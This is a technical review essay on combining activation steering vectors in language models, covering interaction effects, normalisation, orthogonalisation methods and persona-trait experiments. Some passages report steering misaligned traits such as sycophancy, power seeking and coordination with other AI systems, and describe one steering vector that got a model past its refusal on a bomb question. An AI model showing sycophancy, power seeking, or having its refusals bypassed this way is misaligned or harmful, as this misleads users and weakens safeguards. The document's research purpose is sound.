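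A straight-line response to each vector alone, which Ong and colleagues mostly found, doesn't guarantee that the effects add when the vectors are combined. For example, f(x, y) = x·y stays at zero if only x or only y changes from (0, 0), so both responses are straight lines. Increasing both by 1 raises f to 1, and this whole effect comes from their interaction, even though the two directions are orthogonal.

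The interaction depends on uᵀHv, which is proportional to u·v, the quantity that orthogonality concerns, only if f curves equally in every direction. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, measured how unequal the curvature is in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Their f was the model's loss on one target word, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. Across 36 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature ranged from 50 to 3,727. These ratios are rough, since they estimated 40 curvatures out of several thousand and used 12 prompts, but even the lowest is far above the ratio of 1 that equal curvature would give.

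They also found that a mean-difference vector typically has only 1% to 5% of its squared length in the 15 most sharply curved directions. Even this small share can produce a large interaction. Suppose two unit vectors, u and v, each have 2% of their squared length along one direction with a curvature of 1,000, and the curvature is 1 in every other direction. The shared part adds 0.02 to their cosine, and if the remaining parts contribute −0.02, the vectors are orthogonal. But uᵀHv is 0.02×1,000 − 0.02, or about 20. If the curvature were 1 in every direction, uᵀHv would be only 1 even if the two vectors were identical.

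Azizi and colleagues measured the curvature only along single vectors, so nobody knows how often real pairs behave like this invented one. Removing the small components from single vectors improved open-ended text in all 25 conditions tested. It might also reduce interactions between vectors, which would be easy to test.

### Normalisation

Steering vectors interact partly because every layer normalises the residual stream before processing it. In most recent models, this amounts to dividing the vector by its length and rescaling the entries. Adding a steering vector of length 10 to an orthogonal activation of length 10 gives a total length of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so after the division the steering vector's component is 10/14.1 = 0.71. Adding a second steering vector of length 10, orthogonal to both the activation and the first steering vector, raises the total length to √300 = 17.3 and reduces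 the first vector's component to 10/17.3 = 0.58.

Adding the second push reduces the first push's share from 0.71 to 0.58, a loss of 18%, although no two of the three vectors overlap. The interaction is the share with both pushes, minus the share with each push alone, plus the share with neither, or 0.58 − 0.71 − 0 + 0 = −0.13. The original activation's share also falls from 0.71 to 0.58, so the layer receives a weaker version of the text it is supposed to continue. If the pushes had length 1 instead of 10, the first push would lose only 0.5% of its share.

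Normalisation shrinks everything in the residual stream by the same factor, whatever attribute the second vector represents. A random vector of equal length would cause the same shrinkage, so a control with random vectors can distinguish this effect from a conflict between two particular attributes.

### Saturation

Probabilities cannot exceed 1, and this alone can make additive effects look like interference. The log-odds of an event with probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which have no maximum. If the model starts at log-odds of −1 and each vector adds 2, the log-odds go from −1 to 1 to 3. The probability goes from 0.27 to 0.73 to 0.95, so the first vector seems to contribute 0.46 and the second only 0.22.

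| Starting log-odds | Probability at the start | With one vector | With both | Interaction in log-odds | Interaction in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.24 |
| −5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0 | +0.18 |

When a behaviour starts at a low probability, the same two vectors seem to reinforce each other. A study that scores probabilities could therefore report interference for common behaviours and synergy for rare ones solely because of the scale.

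There is some evidence that log-odds are the right scale for steering. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) pushed Llama-3.1-8B towards personas such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist by both putting up to 128 example answers in the prompt and adding a mean-difference vector for the same persona. They measured the probability that the model answered a yes-or-no question as the persona would. They then fitted a formula in which the log-odds are the sum of the model's starting inclination, a shift from the vector and a term that grows with the number of examples. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities averaged 0.98 across five personas.

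The correlation would be high even with small systematic errors, because the curves run from near 0 to near 1. The experiment also combined a vector with a prompt, both promoting the same persona, and two vectors for different attributes might behave differently. Still, Bigelow and colleagues show that effects that look abrupt and uneven as probabilities can be close to additive in log-odds.

Log-odds also have a mathematical advantage. Azizi and colleagues split H into two parts, one from converting the model's final word scores into a loss and one from the layers in between. They expect the conversion to contribute more. If f is instead the log-odds between two possible next words, it equals the difference between their final scores, so the conversion contributes no curvature and any remaining interaction comes from the network.

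### Inventive plus nervous

In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report the cleanest published case of additive scores. They made vectors for the ten poles of the Big Five personality dimensions in Qwen2.5-7B and added them at layer 20. GPT-4.1-mini rated each trait from 0 to 100. In one experiment, they combined the inventive and nervous vectors, each with a coefficient of 1. They also tracked carelessness, because the nervous and careless vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.60.

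| Vectors added | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both, if effects add up | 88.2 | 45.4 | 11.2 |
| Both, as measured | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |

Both target traits came within a point of the sum, and the side effect on carelessness matched it exactly. The exact match is partly luck, since the 95% confidence intervals in a similar experiment by the same group were about ±1 point. The results also don't establish whether the effects add in rating points or in log-odds. Treating the carelessness ratings as percentages and adding the effects in log-odds gives a prediction of 12.9 instead of 11.2, a difference not much larger than the noise.

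Feng and colleagues tested an easy pair, choosing the inventive vector because it barely overlaps with the other two, and they used only one strength. They did not repeat the test with calm and careless, which have a cosine similarity of −0.71, or with outgoing and careless, which have a cosine similarity of 0.64.

Another of their experiments is less favourable to additivity than they suggest. They held the outgoing vector at a coefficient of 1 and varied the compassionate vector. The outgoing score stayed between 84.2 and 86.1 throughout, which they take as evidence that the two traits are independent. But their separate measurements of the compassionate vector alone allow a comparison of its effect on its own trait:

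| Coefficient of the compassionate vector | Compassion score, vector alone | Compassion score, with outgoing added |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 71.8 | 85.3 |
| 0 | 90.8 | 91.0 |
| 1 | 95.9 | 96.2 |
| 2 | 97.1 | 98.4 |

Subtracting the compassionate vector lowered compassion by 19.0 points on its own but by only 5.7 points with the outgoing vector present. The interaction is 85.3 − 71.8 − 91.0 + 90.8 = 13.3 points, about ten times the confidence interval. It remains on a log-odds scale, where the drop is 1.35 alone and 0.56 in the pair. The unsteered score is already above 90, so a ceiling may be masking part of the outgoing vector's own effect on compassion, though scores of up to 98.4 were possible. The columns also come from different experiments, so an unreported difference in procedure could explain the gap. If the gap is real, one pair of vectors from this set is additive and another clearly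 is not.

Weak combinations in other studies are harder to interpret. Subbiah and colleagues report that every method they tried for applying two style vectors cut the judged style by at least 15%, and Zeng and colleagues found that 40 of 171 pairs were destructive. Either result could come from cross-effects, where one vector changes the other's trait, and these can occur even when the effects are additive. Ruling them out requires each trait's score when only the other vector is on, which these comparisons mostly omit.

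It is also unclear whether behaviours combine linearly when their steering vectors are nearly orthogonal. When Kang and colleagues applied three such vectors at once, the results varied more across languages than with either of the two pairs they had tested.

### Joint directions and their leftovers

*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (Zai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether directions add. It extracts a direction for each pair of traits straight from examples, then measures how much of that direction the two single-trait directions explain. The traits are the eight "functions" of Carl Jung's personality theory: thinking, feeling, sensing and intuition, each in an introverted and an extroverted form. The theory has little support in modern psychology, and the paper uses it only for labels.

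Zai and colleagues used over 2,100 fictional characters. A large Llama model wrote a short self-description for each character, and a smaller model answered a questionnaire in that character's role, which gave the character a score for every function. To find the direction for a single function, they had the model answer five open questions as each of the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring characters, then took the difference between the two groups' average activations. They found joint directions the same way, but ranked the characters by the sum of their scores on two functions.

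With every direction scaled to length 1, they then looked for the weights that bring the single directions u₁ and u₂ closest to the joint direction u₁₂:

u₁₂ = w₁·u₁ + w₂·u₂ + r

The length of the residual r is 0 if the single directions explain everything and 1 if they explain nothing. These are the averages over 12 pairs of functions:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
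| Residual, using the pair's own functions | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Residual, using unrelated functions | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Residual for a random vector | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Because lengths combine by their squares, a residual of 0.38 on Llama means that the single directions account for about 1 − 0.38² = 86% of the joint direction's squared length, compared with about 41% for unrelated functions. The residual varies by pair. On Llama, it was 0.24 for introverted intuition with extroverted thinking and 0.65 for introverted sensing with extroverted intuition.

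A joint direction can lie near the plane of two directions without being their sum. For introverted thinking with extroverted intuition on Llama, the best weights were 0.93 and 0.25, so the joint direction is mostly the thinking direction. On Gemma, half of the pairs had one weight of 0.15 or less, and one had a weight of −0.69. Simply adding the two unit vectors would often give a noticeably different direction from the one derived from the examples.

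Each average uses ten characters, so two estimates of the same direction from different characters would also differ. Some of the residual must therefore be noise, and extracting each single direction twice would have shown how much. Ranking by a sum, however, favours a good fit, because it admits characters who score extremely high on one function and moderately on the other, and some of them probably appear in the single-function groups too. Choosing only characters who score high on both functions would test the conjunction more strictly.

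The leftover part could still be important for behaviour. If one has examples with neither attribute, with each one and with both, and writes m for the average activation of each group, the part of the joint direction that the single ones miss is

m(both) − m(first only) − m(second only) + m(neither)

This is the same kind of interaction, but in an activation rather than a score. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, isolated such interactions in a task where the model has to infer the gap between two months and apply it to a third. For example, if one meeting runs from January to March, another of the same length that starts in May ends in July. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on every combination of three months and split each activation exactly into an average, a part for each month, a part for each pair and a part for all three together.

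The part for the first two months encoded the gap between them. Removing it at layers 15 to 17 caused the largest drop in accuracy, and from about layer 18 the model depended on the three-way part instead. When Arora and colleagues kept only the average and the three-way part at those later layers, accuracy rose above that of the unmodified model. The model was therefore using information that no sum of single-month directions contains. A warm, brief reply may not require such information, even though arithmetic on months does.

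A leftover can also be harmless, because very different directions sometimes have the same effect. In a 2024 experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, researchers started with a vector at layer 8 that made the model answer in computer code. They then searched for more vectors with the same effect on the activations at layer 16, requiring each to be orthogonal to all the previous ones. About 800 of these vectors still produced code. With one of them, the model answered a question about building a bomb by writing a Python class named "Bomb".

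This could have a linear explanation. Suppose that writing code depends on a single direction and that each vector has a small component along it. The squared cosines of orthogonal vectors with any one direction add up to at most 1, so 800 vectors could each have a cosine of √(1/800) = 0.035. The vectors found by the search were up to about 20 units long, so their components along the direction would be up to about 0.7. The original vector had length 7 and would need a cosine of only 0.1 to match that.

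The average of the first 20 of the 800 vectors produced a refusal instead of code, probably because it was too short. The average of 20 orthogonal vectors of length 20 has length 20/√20 ≈ 4.5, and even single vectors from the search failed when shortened to 7. Averages of n vectors produced code again when multiplied by √n. This is consistent with the vectors' effects adding together, but nobody measured the effects precisely enough to test that.

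We can therefore infer little about behaviour from the residual of 0.38 for the Jungian directions. The fitted sum might steer the model as well as the joint direction does, or it might lack the part that matters for steering. Zai and colleagues did not test this by steering with the sum.

### When one direction is a poor fit

Steering vectors can be unpredictable even when used alone. Joschka Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examines this in Llama 2 7B Chat using 36 multiple-choice datasets. Depending on the dataset, steering made the intended answer less likely on 3% to 50% of the questions.

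The best predictor of unreliable steering was variation in direction among the difference vectors, each taken from a single pair of prompts. For the most steerable behaviours, these vectors were about twice as long as their average, which is the steering vector. For the least steerable, they were more than four times as long. If the difference vectors are all equally long, these ratios correspond to average cosines with the steering vector of about 0.5 and less than 0.25. Braun also extracted steering vectors from seven kinds of prompt. The cosines between these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but they worked about equally well, and mostly on the same behaviours. Braun concludes that a single direction approximates the unreliable behaviours badly, so better prompts will not make steering them reliable. The evidence is correlational and comes from one model.

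The thesis leaves combinations to future work, but its results are relevant to them. The interaction measures how the effect of u changes when v moves the activation. Changing the prompt also moves the activation, which often changes the size of a vector's effect and sometimes reverses it. A second vector moves the activation less freely than a new prompt does, so the interaction may be milder. Still, additivity is least likely to hold for behaviours whose vectors work on some questions and have the opposite effect on others.

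### A decisive test

Settling this question would require testing each pair of vectors over a full grid of coefficients. With five strengths per vector, from zero to the strength that works best alone, each pair has 25 settings. The interaction can be measured at the 16 settings where both vectors are on. If curvature causes the interaction, doubling both coefficients should roughly quadruple it as long as the pushes are small. An interaction that stays at zero and then appears abruptly as the coefficients increase would suggest a threshold.

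The score should be the log-odds between two next words or answers, one showing the attribute and one not, and the interaction should be calculated for each prompt before any averaging. A smaller test on open-ended replies would have to follow, because vectors that work on multiple-choice questions don't always work in free text. The score for that test could be the log-odds of the share of replies that a classifier identifies as showing the attribute. This requires attributes whose share stays well away from 0% and 100%, where the log-odds become infinite.

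Each grid also needs a copy in which a random vector of equal length replaces the second vector. Shih and colleagues used such controls for single vectors, rescaling random directions and vectors from other tasks to the length of the vector they were testing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a brevity vector weakens a German vector by 0.5 in log-odds and random vectors weaken it by 0.4. Most of the loss would then come from normalisation or general damage, and only 0.1 would be specific to brevity. The random vectors should have the same spread as real activations, because a direction the model never uses might have little effect and make the real second vector look more disruptive than it is.

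The same experiment can also test joint directions. For each pair of attributes, one would extract a direction from examples with both, scale it to the length of the sum of the separate directions, and compare its effects with those of the sum. If the two steer equally well despite a large residual, additivity can fail without making the sum less effective for steering.

Finally, the test needs many pairs of vectors, with cosines from strongly negative to strongly positive. Twenty attributes give 190 pairs. With 100 prompts for each attribute in a pair, the 16 settings with both vectors on take 190×16×200 = 608,000 runs, and the single vectors and random controls would bring the total to roughly a million. Each run is one forward pass that generates no text, so the test needs modest compute compared with the 128,000 full replies that Ong and colleagues generated for each model. With that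 many pairs, one could also check whether the cosine, the curvature or the consistency of the examples predicts which pairs interact.

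## Making the vectors independent by orthogonalisation

When two steering vectors overlap, an operator can remove the overlap before the model generates text. This takes a little arithmetic and no training, and it stops the vectors from cancelling each other when they are added. It reduces side effects much less, because those also depend on how the later layers respond to each vector.

### Subtracting the shared part

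Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation leaves one vector as it is and subtracts from the other the part that lies along it. For unit vectors u₁ and u₂ with cosine c, the new second vector is

u₂' = u₂ − c·u₁

For unit steering vectors u₁ and u₂ with dot product c, orthogonalisation replaces u₂ with u₂' = u₂ − cu₁. The dot product of u₂' with u₁ is c − c = 0, and the length of u₂' is √(1 − c²). Orthogonalising a third vector would remove its components along both u₁ and u₂'.

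For closely related behaviours, the subtraction removes much of the second vector. In Llama 2 7B Chat, Ogasawara and colleagues found a cosine of 0.87 between the vectors for power seeking and for coordinating with other AI systems. Gram–Schmidt would leave √(1 − 0.87²) = 0.49 of the second vector's length, and the remainder would point about 60° away from the original second vector. Scaling the remainder back to the original length roughly doubles it, along with any error in the estimate. The result also depends on the order, because whichever vector comes first stays intact and the other loses about half its length.

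Symmetric orthogonalisation, also known as Löwdin orthogonalisation, avoids this choice by changing every vector a little. It finds the perpendicular unit vectors that are, taken together, closest to the originals. If the rows of a matrix D are the original unit vectors, the new ones are the rows of

D' = (D·Dᵀ)^(−1/2)·D

where D·Dᵀ is the table of cosines between them. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.87 are about 30° apart, so each turns another 30° away from the other. Both then have a cosine of 0.86 with their originals, whereas Gram–Schmidt gives 1 for one vector and 0.49 for the other.

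Both methods produce vectors that lie in the plane spanned by the two original vectors. Adding a·u₁ + b·u₂' gives the same activation as adding (a − bc)·u₁ + b·u₂, so plain addition can always match an orthogonalised sum by using different coefficients. Orthogonalisation changes what the coefficients mean, which makes them easier to tune one at a time, but it doesn't let the operator reach any new activations. It therefore cannot supply the part of a joint direction that Zai and colleagues found outside the plane of the single directions. This may be why Subbiah and colleagues gained little from removing the overlap between writing styles.

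### What a right angle guarantees

Once two steering vectors are perpendicular, adding one doesn't move the activation along the other, so they cannot cancel. This is guaranteed only at the layer where they are added, and only for movement along the vectors themselves.

The next layer's normalisation can make perpendicular vectors no longer perpendicular, because it usually multiplies each entry of the stream by a learned factor. For example, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) are perpendicular, but if the next layer doubled the second entry, they would become (0.6, 1.6) and (0.8, −1.2), with a cosine of −0.58. Later layers may also detect a behaviour along a different direction from the one that steers it, so two perpendicular vectors can have side effects of opposite sign. The interaction term, uᵀHv, can also be large when u·v is zero.

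### Pushing an activation or setting it

Ogasawara and colleagues combine orthogonalisation with a different way of steering. Ordinary steering pushes, adding the same vector to every activation, so an activation that was already warm becomes warmer still. Their parameterised steering sets the activation to a chosen level t along the unit vector u:

x' = x + (t − x·u)·u

The shift is large for an activation far below the target level and zero for one already there, so applying the operation again changes nothing. The strength ranges from −1, the average level of the negative examples, to +1, the average of the positive ones. Stolfo and colleagues' adjusted coefficient for format instructions worked in much the same way.

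When two attributes overlap, the result of setting one after the other depends on the order, which doesn't happen with pushing. The second attribute reaches its target level, but setting it shifts the first away from its own. Suppose the unit vectors are u₁ = (0.6, 0.8) for warmth and u₂ = (1, 0) for sycophancy, and the activation x = (2, 1.6) has a level of 2.48 along warmth and 2 along sycophancy. The operator wants warmth at 3 and sycophancy at 0. If the operator sets warmth first, the activation ends at about (0, 2.02), with sycophancy at 0 but warmth at only 1.6. If the operator sets sycophancy first, warmth ends at 3 but sycophancy ends at 1.03.

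### Separate coordinates

To remove the dependence on order, Ogasawara and colleagues describe each activation by how much of each steering vector it contains:

1. They put the k steering vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix U.
2. They compute Q, a set of perpendicular unit vectors that spans the same space, and V = QᵀU, which expresses each steering vector in terms of Q. They do this only once.
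3. For each activation x, they compute its part inside that space, q = Qᵀx, and set aside the remainder, r = x − Qq.
4. They solve V·z = q. The entries of z are the amounts of each steering vector in the activation, so x = r + z₁·u₁ + … + z_k·u_k.
5. They rescale each entry so that −1 and +1 correspond to the averages of the negative and positive examples, set it to the chosen level, and reverse the rescaling.
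6. They rebuild the activation as x' = r + QVz', where z' holds the new amounts.

In the example, x = 2·u₁ + 0.8·u₂, so its coordinates are 2 and 0.8. Setting them to 3 and 0, in either order, gives (1.8, 2.4). The last step takes little compute even in a large model, because the calculation involves only k coordinates and does not change the remainder r.

The coordinates are independent, but the vectors still overlap. For example, the activation (1.8, 2.4) has a sycophancy coordinate of 0, but its dot product with the sycophancy vector is 1.8. If the later layers respond to that dot product, a strong sycophancy signal will remain, but if they respond to something closer to the coordinate, the method has removed the signal completely.

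Overlap also remains when the operator adds to these coordinates instead of setting their values. Adding d to coordinate j changes the rebuilt activation by QV(z' − z) = d·u_j, the same change that plain addition makes. Any advantage of using these coordinates must therefore come from setting their values.

This makes one published result puzzling. Ogasawara and colleagues report that an "orthogonal" version of additive steering performs much better than ordinary addition. But the only additive variant in their appendices is the update allowed in step 5, which is the same as ordinary addition by their formula. The difference must come from a detail they do not specify, perhaps different coefficients, or making the vectors perpendicular before adding them.

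### How much the second trait still matters

Ogasawara and colleagues tested traits such as power seeking, wealth seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) on Llama 2 7B Chat. They used two-choice questions and scored each trait by how much higher the model rated the answer that showed it. To measure how sensitive one trait was to another, they fixed the first trait's steering strength, varied the second's from −2 to 2 and took the standard deviation of the first trait's score.

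For pairs with cosines from 0.62 to 0.87, average sensitivity fell from 1.51 under plain addition to 0.83 with setting in separate coordinates. Setting without separate coordinates gave a sensitivity of 0.98 for the trait set first and 0.36 for the trait set second, an average of 0.67. The separate coordinates therefore did not lower average sensitivity further, but they removed the disadvantage of being set first.

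A method could also score well on sensitivity simply by having little effect. Ogasawara and colleagues therefore measured each trait's range, the difference between its highest and lowest scores as its own strength went from −1 to +1. These are the averages for the strongly overlapping pairs:

| Test | Strength of the other trait | Plain addition | Setting | Setting in separate coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
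| Llama 2, two-choice questions | −1 | 1.55 | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| Llama 2, two-choice questions | +1 | 1.79 | 3.04 | 3.51 |
| Qwen3-8B, two-choice questions | −1 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-8B, two-choice questions | +1 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Replies rated 0–10 by GPT-5-mini | −1 | 1.95 | 0.09 | 2.24 |
| Replies rated 0–10 by GPT-5-mini | +1 | 2.79 | 0.16 | 3.29 |

On Llama 2, the lower sensitivity was clearly not due to weaker steering, but the other results are less favourable. On Qwen3-8B, plain addition had the larger range when the other trait was raised. In rated replies, separate coordinates beat plain addition by only about 15% to 18%. Setting without separate coordinates had almost no effect on these replies, although it had worked well on the two-choice questions, and the article doesn't explain why. Range is also a lenient measure because it counts movement in the wrong direction.

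A further comparison is with MAT-STEER, a trained method that penalises overlap between its vectors. Ogasawara and colleagues could not reproduce its data split, so they compared improvements over two different baselines:

| | BBQ (bias) | Toxigen (toxicity) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAT-STEER: unsteered score | 51.8 | 48.1 | 49.9 |
| MAT-STEER: gain | 8.5 | 9.5 | 12.0 |
| Ogasawara and colleagues: unsteered score | 59.5 | 89.0 | 63.0 |
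| Setting: gain | 12.5 | 7.0 | 21.0 |
| Setting in separate coordinates: gain | 10.0 | 6.0 | 15.5 |

The table cannot show which group's method is better because the baselines differ, and a gain of 6 points from 89 is hard to compare with a gain of 9.5 from 48. The last two rows share a baseline, and in those rows the version without separate coordinates gained more on all three datasets.

### Warmth and sycophancy again

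In the therapy example, the warmth score is how often the model prefers a warm answer to a cold one with the same content. It was 61.5% without steering, 30% with plain addition, 42% with the unexplained additive variant, and 43% with setting in separate coordinates. All three methods lowered sycophancy from 85% to 51.5%, so the two that kept more warmth reduced sycophancy as much as plain addition did.

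The new methods recovered about two fifths of the warmth that plain addition had lost. Ogasawara and colleagues say the methods "mostly" decouple the traits, but this overstates the result, since the steered model still chose the cold answer more often than the warm one. The main problem was still the cross-effect of subtracting the sycophancy vector.

They attribute the remaining loss to entanglement that a linear method cannot remove. As evidence, they note that the average sycophantic answer still lies close to the average cold one in the new coordinates. But that closeness alone would predict the opposite result, because moving away from sycophancy should also move the model away from coldness. The warmth vector may also be flawed, because the very warm answers used to make it were longer than the very cold ones in 79.5% of cases, despite attempts to control length.

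Sycophancy also overlaps with a behaviour that an operator would want to keep. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes giving up a correct answer when a user merely objects from correcting a wrong answer when shown evidence. Before any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B gave up correct answers in 70.5% of cases and corrected wrong ones in 60.7%, averaged over four datasets. The two steering directions point partly the same way, and many of the same neurons and attention heads drive both behaviours. On one of the datasets, training the model to resist pressure cut unjustified retreats by 33 points, but it also cut justified corrections by about 50 points. When Ma and colleagues orthogonalised the two directions before steering, the model became only modestly more selective, and the gain depended on the model. Orthogonalising separates the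 vectors where they are injected, but any components that produce both behaviours remain shared.

### Perpendicular vectors with the same side effects

In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) provide the most direct test of whether orthogonal vectors give independent control. They extracted a vector for each Big Five trait in Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B, then compared the original vectors with five altered sets, including Gram–Schmidt and symmetric versions. They steered one trait at a time, upwards and downwards with equal strength, while the model answered interview questions based on a personality questionnaire. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 1 to 5 on all five traits. A vector's effect on a trait is that trait's rating under upward steering minus its rating under downward steering, so the effect cannot exceed 4.

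Symmetric orthogonalisation reduced the cosines between the vectors to below 0.00000001. On Llama, the effects changed as follows:

| Steered trait | Original: effect on itself | Original: largest side effect | Orthogonal: effect on itself | Orthogonal: largest side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
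| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

The largest side effect averaged 3.1 points before orthogonalisation and 2.9 after it. On Ministral it fell from 2.6 to 2.2. The orthogonal openness vector raised extraversion by 3.0 points, slightly more than it raised openness. Fluency also fell. For openness, it dropped from 5.0 to 4.4 under upward steering and from 3.8 to 2.8 under downward steering. The figures for the original vectors come from an earlier article by the same group, so a difference in set-up could account for some of the drop.

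The judge, GPT-4o-mini, may have inflated the side effects. The published averages are all multiples of a tenth, a ninth or an eighth, matching the 10, 9 or 8 questions that the standard questionnaire has for the steered trait, so the judge seems to have rated the same few answers on every trait. An answer about enjoying art gives little evidence of conscientiousness, and the judge might rate it highly simply because it sounds positive. Openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness did tend to rise together while neuroticism fell, as they would if the judge were rating a general impression of a pleasant character. The effects are also so close to the maximum that a real reduction in a side effect could go unseen. Still, errors by the judge are unlikely to explain side effects as large as the intended ones.

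Bhandari and colleagues also report that Gram–Schmidt "destroys" the meaning of some traits. On Llama, for example, steering towards extraversion lowered it by 3.1 points. This is probably a software artefact. Gram–Schmidt cannot reverse a vector, because the dot product of u₂' with u₂ is 1 − c², which is never negative. Yet at least one of their vectors came out exactly reversed. Standard routines for this calculation can return vectors with the opposite sign, and flipping those vectors back would fix the problem.

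### Cross-effects are not interference

Bhandari and colleagues measured cross-effects but never applied two vectors together, so they did not test for interference. Vectors with side effects can still be combined if those effects are predictable. Feng and colleagues left their personality vectors overlapping and still correctly predicted how the nervous vector would affect carelessness in a combination. They also expected that subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one would keep extraversion high while lowering agreeableness, and it did.

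If effects add up, an operator could choose coefficients from the measured side effects and ignore the angles between vectors. In Bhandari and colleagues' results for orthogonal vectors on Llama, the openness vector raises openness by 2.9 and extraversion by 3.0, while the extraversion vector raises openness by 1.9 and extraversion by 3.0. Subtracting the extraversion vector from the openness vector would then leave extraversion unchanged and raise openness by 1.0, about a third of the intended effect. The calculation ignores the limits of the rating scale, but it shows how much controlling one trait independently could weaken the intended effect, even when the vectors are orthogonal.

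A better reply to Bhandari and colleagues is to train each vector with the earlier ones already active. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* does this for the Big Five, also mainly on Llama-3-8B. Each steering vector is the weight vector w of a classifier that separates high from low examples of a trait. For every vector after the first, the researchers train the classifier partly on activations that the earlier vectors have shifted by random amounts. A shift of size a along a direction p changes the classifier's score by a·(w·p). Because the shift is unrelated to the correct label, it only adds noise, and training pushes w·p towards zero. This makes the new vector nearly perpendicular to the shift that the earlier vector produces at that layer, which matters more than its angle to the vector originally injected.

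The researchers then steered towards high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness at once. The traits are rated from 1 to 5, and lower perplexity is better:

| | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 10.0 |
| Vectors trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.2 |
| Vectors trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.1 | 2.62 | 14.5 |

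Sequential training moved all three traits further than separate training did and damaged the text less. The sequential vectors also gave higher trait scores at equal perplexity, so excessive strength doesn't explain why the separate vectors failed. These results are good evidence that several traits can be steered together despite their side effects, but weaker evidence that orthogonality is the reason, because the sequential vectors differ from the separate ones in more than their angles. The article doesn't include a comparison with separately trained vectors made perpendicular by Gram–Schmidt, which would show how much the angles contribute.

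Some associations may need changes to the model itself. Hahm and colleagues removed the direction for discouraging friendships from their rubber-duck vector, but the vector still discouraged friendships. They prevented a similar effect of fine-tuning by making the model unlearn the associated behaviour. That requires knowing which behaviour to remove, and one association can lead to another. They trained a model on documents linking the rubber-duck style to discouraging friendships and on others linking discouraging friendships to recommending whisky. After fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of replies to relevant questions, although no document had linked that style to whisky.

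### Big Five directions that start out nearly perpendicular

The overlap between personality vectors depends partly on how researchers extract them. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025) had Llama 3.3 70B complete a Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. It then used linear regression at every layer to find the direction that best predicted each trait's score from the activations. These directions were close to perpendicular without any correction.

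If the extraverted examples also tend to be more open, a mean-difference vector for extraversion will partly encode openness. A direction fitted by regression to predict extraversion is less likely to include openness. However, the directions could also be nearly perpendicular because of noise. Each trait had ten questions with five possible answers, so there were at most 41 different scores, and the researchers averaged the activations at each score before fitting. Because each activation has thousands of entries, many different directions fit so few points perfectly, and random ones would be nearly perpendicular anyway. The directions cannot be pure noise, because they also separated adjectives associated with high and low levels of each trait.

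Predicting a trait well did not make these directions good for steering. Frising and Balcells asked the model to choose five statements about itself from a list of ten, half extraverted and half introverted. The best extraversion vector moved its choices steadily from the introverted end to the extraverted end. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, the vector had no visible effect at any strength they tested, and it changed open-ended answers very little. They tested steering only on extraversion, so their results don't contradict Bhandari and colleagues' finding. Nobody has yet measured whether steering with these regression directions leaves the other four traits unchanged.

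## Steering inside a shared subspace

Orthogonalisation still treats each attribute as a single direction. Some methods instead give each attribute a plane or a larger region of activation space. They merge these regions into one subspace, which is the set of all points reachable by combining a few chosen directions, and make a single change to the activation within it.

### A plane for each attribute

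ORBIT, the method of Ghasemi and colleagues, extends Angular Steering, which turns an activation towards one attribute without changing its length. For K attributes it works as follows:

1. Each attribute gets a plane with two axes. The first is its mean-difference vector. The second is the direction in which the individual pairs of examples vary most around that average, made perpendicular to the first.
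2. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to find perpendicular directions that span a set of vectors, turns the 2K axes into one joint basis E.
3. At each token, ORBIT measures the activation's projection on each attribute's unit vector, s_k = h·u_k, and sets a weight g_k = max(0, −s_k). An attribute whose projection is already positive gets a weight of zero.
4. The weighted sum r = Σ g_k·u_k, divided by its length, is the target direction t. If every weight is zero, the activation stays as it is.
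5. ORBIT splits the activation into the part inside the joint subspace, h_in = EEᵀh, and the remainder. It points the inside part at the target, keeps its length, and adds the remainder back:

h' = (h − h_in) + ‖h_in‖·t

This leaves the activation's total length unchanged, so ORBIT can act twice in every layer, while plain addition in the same study acts at only one.

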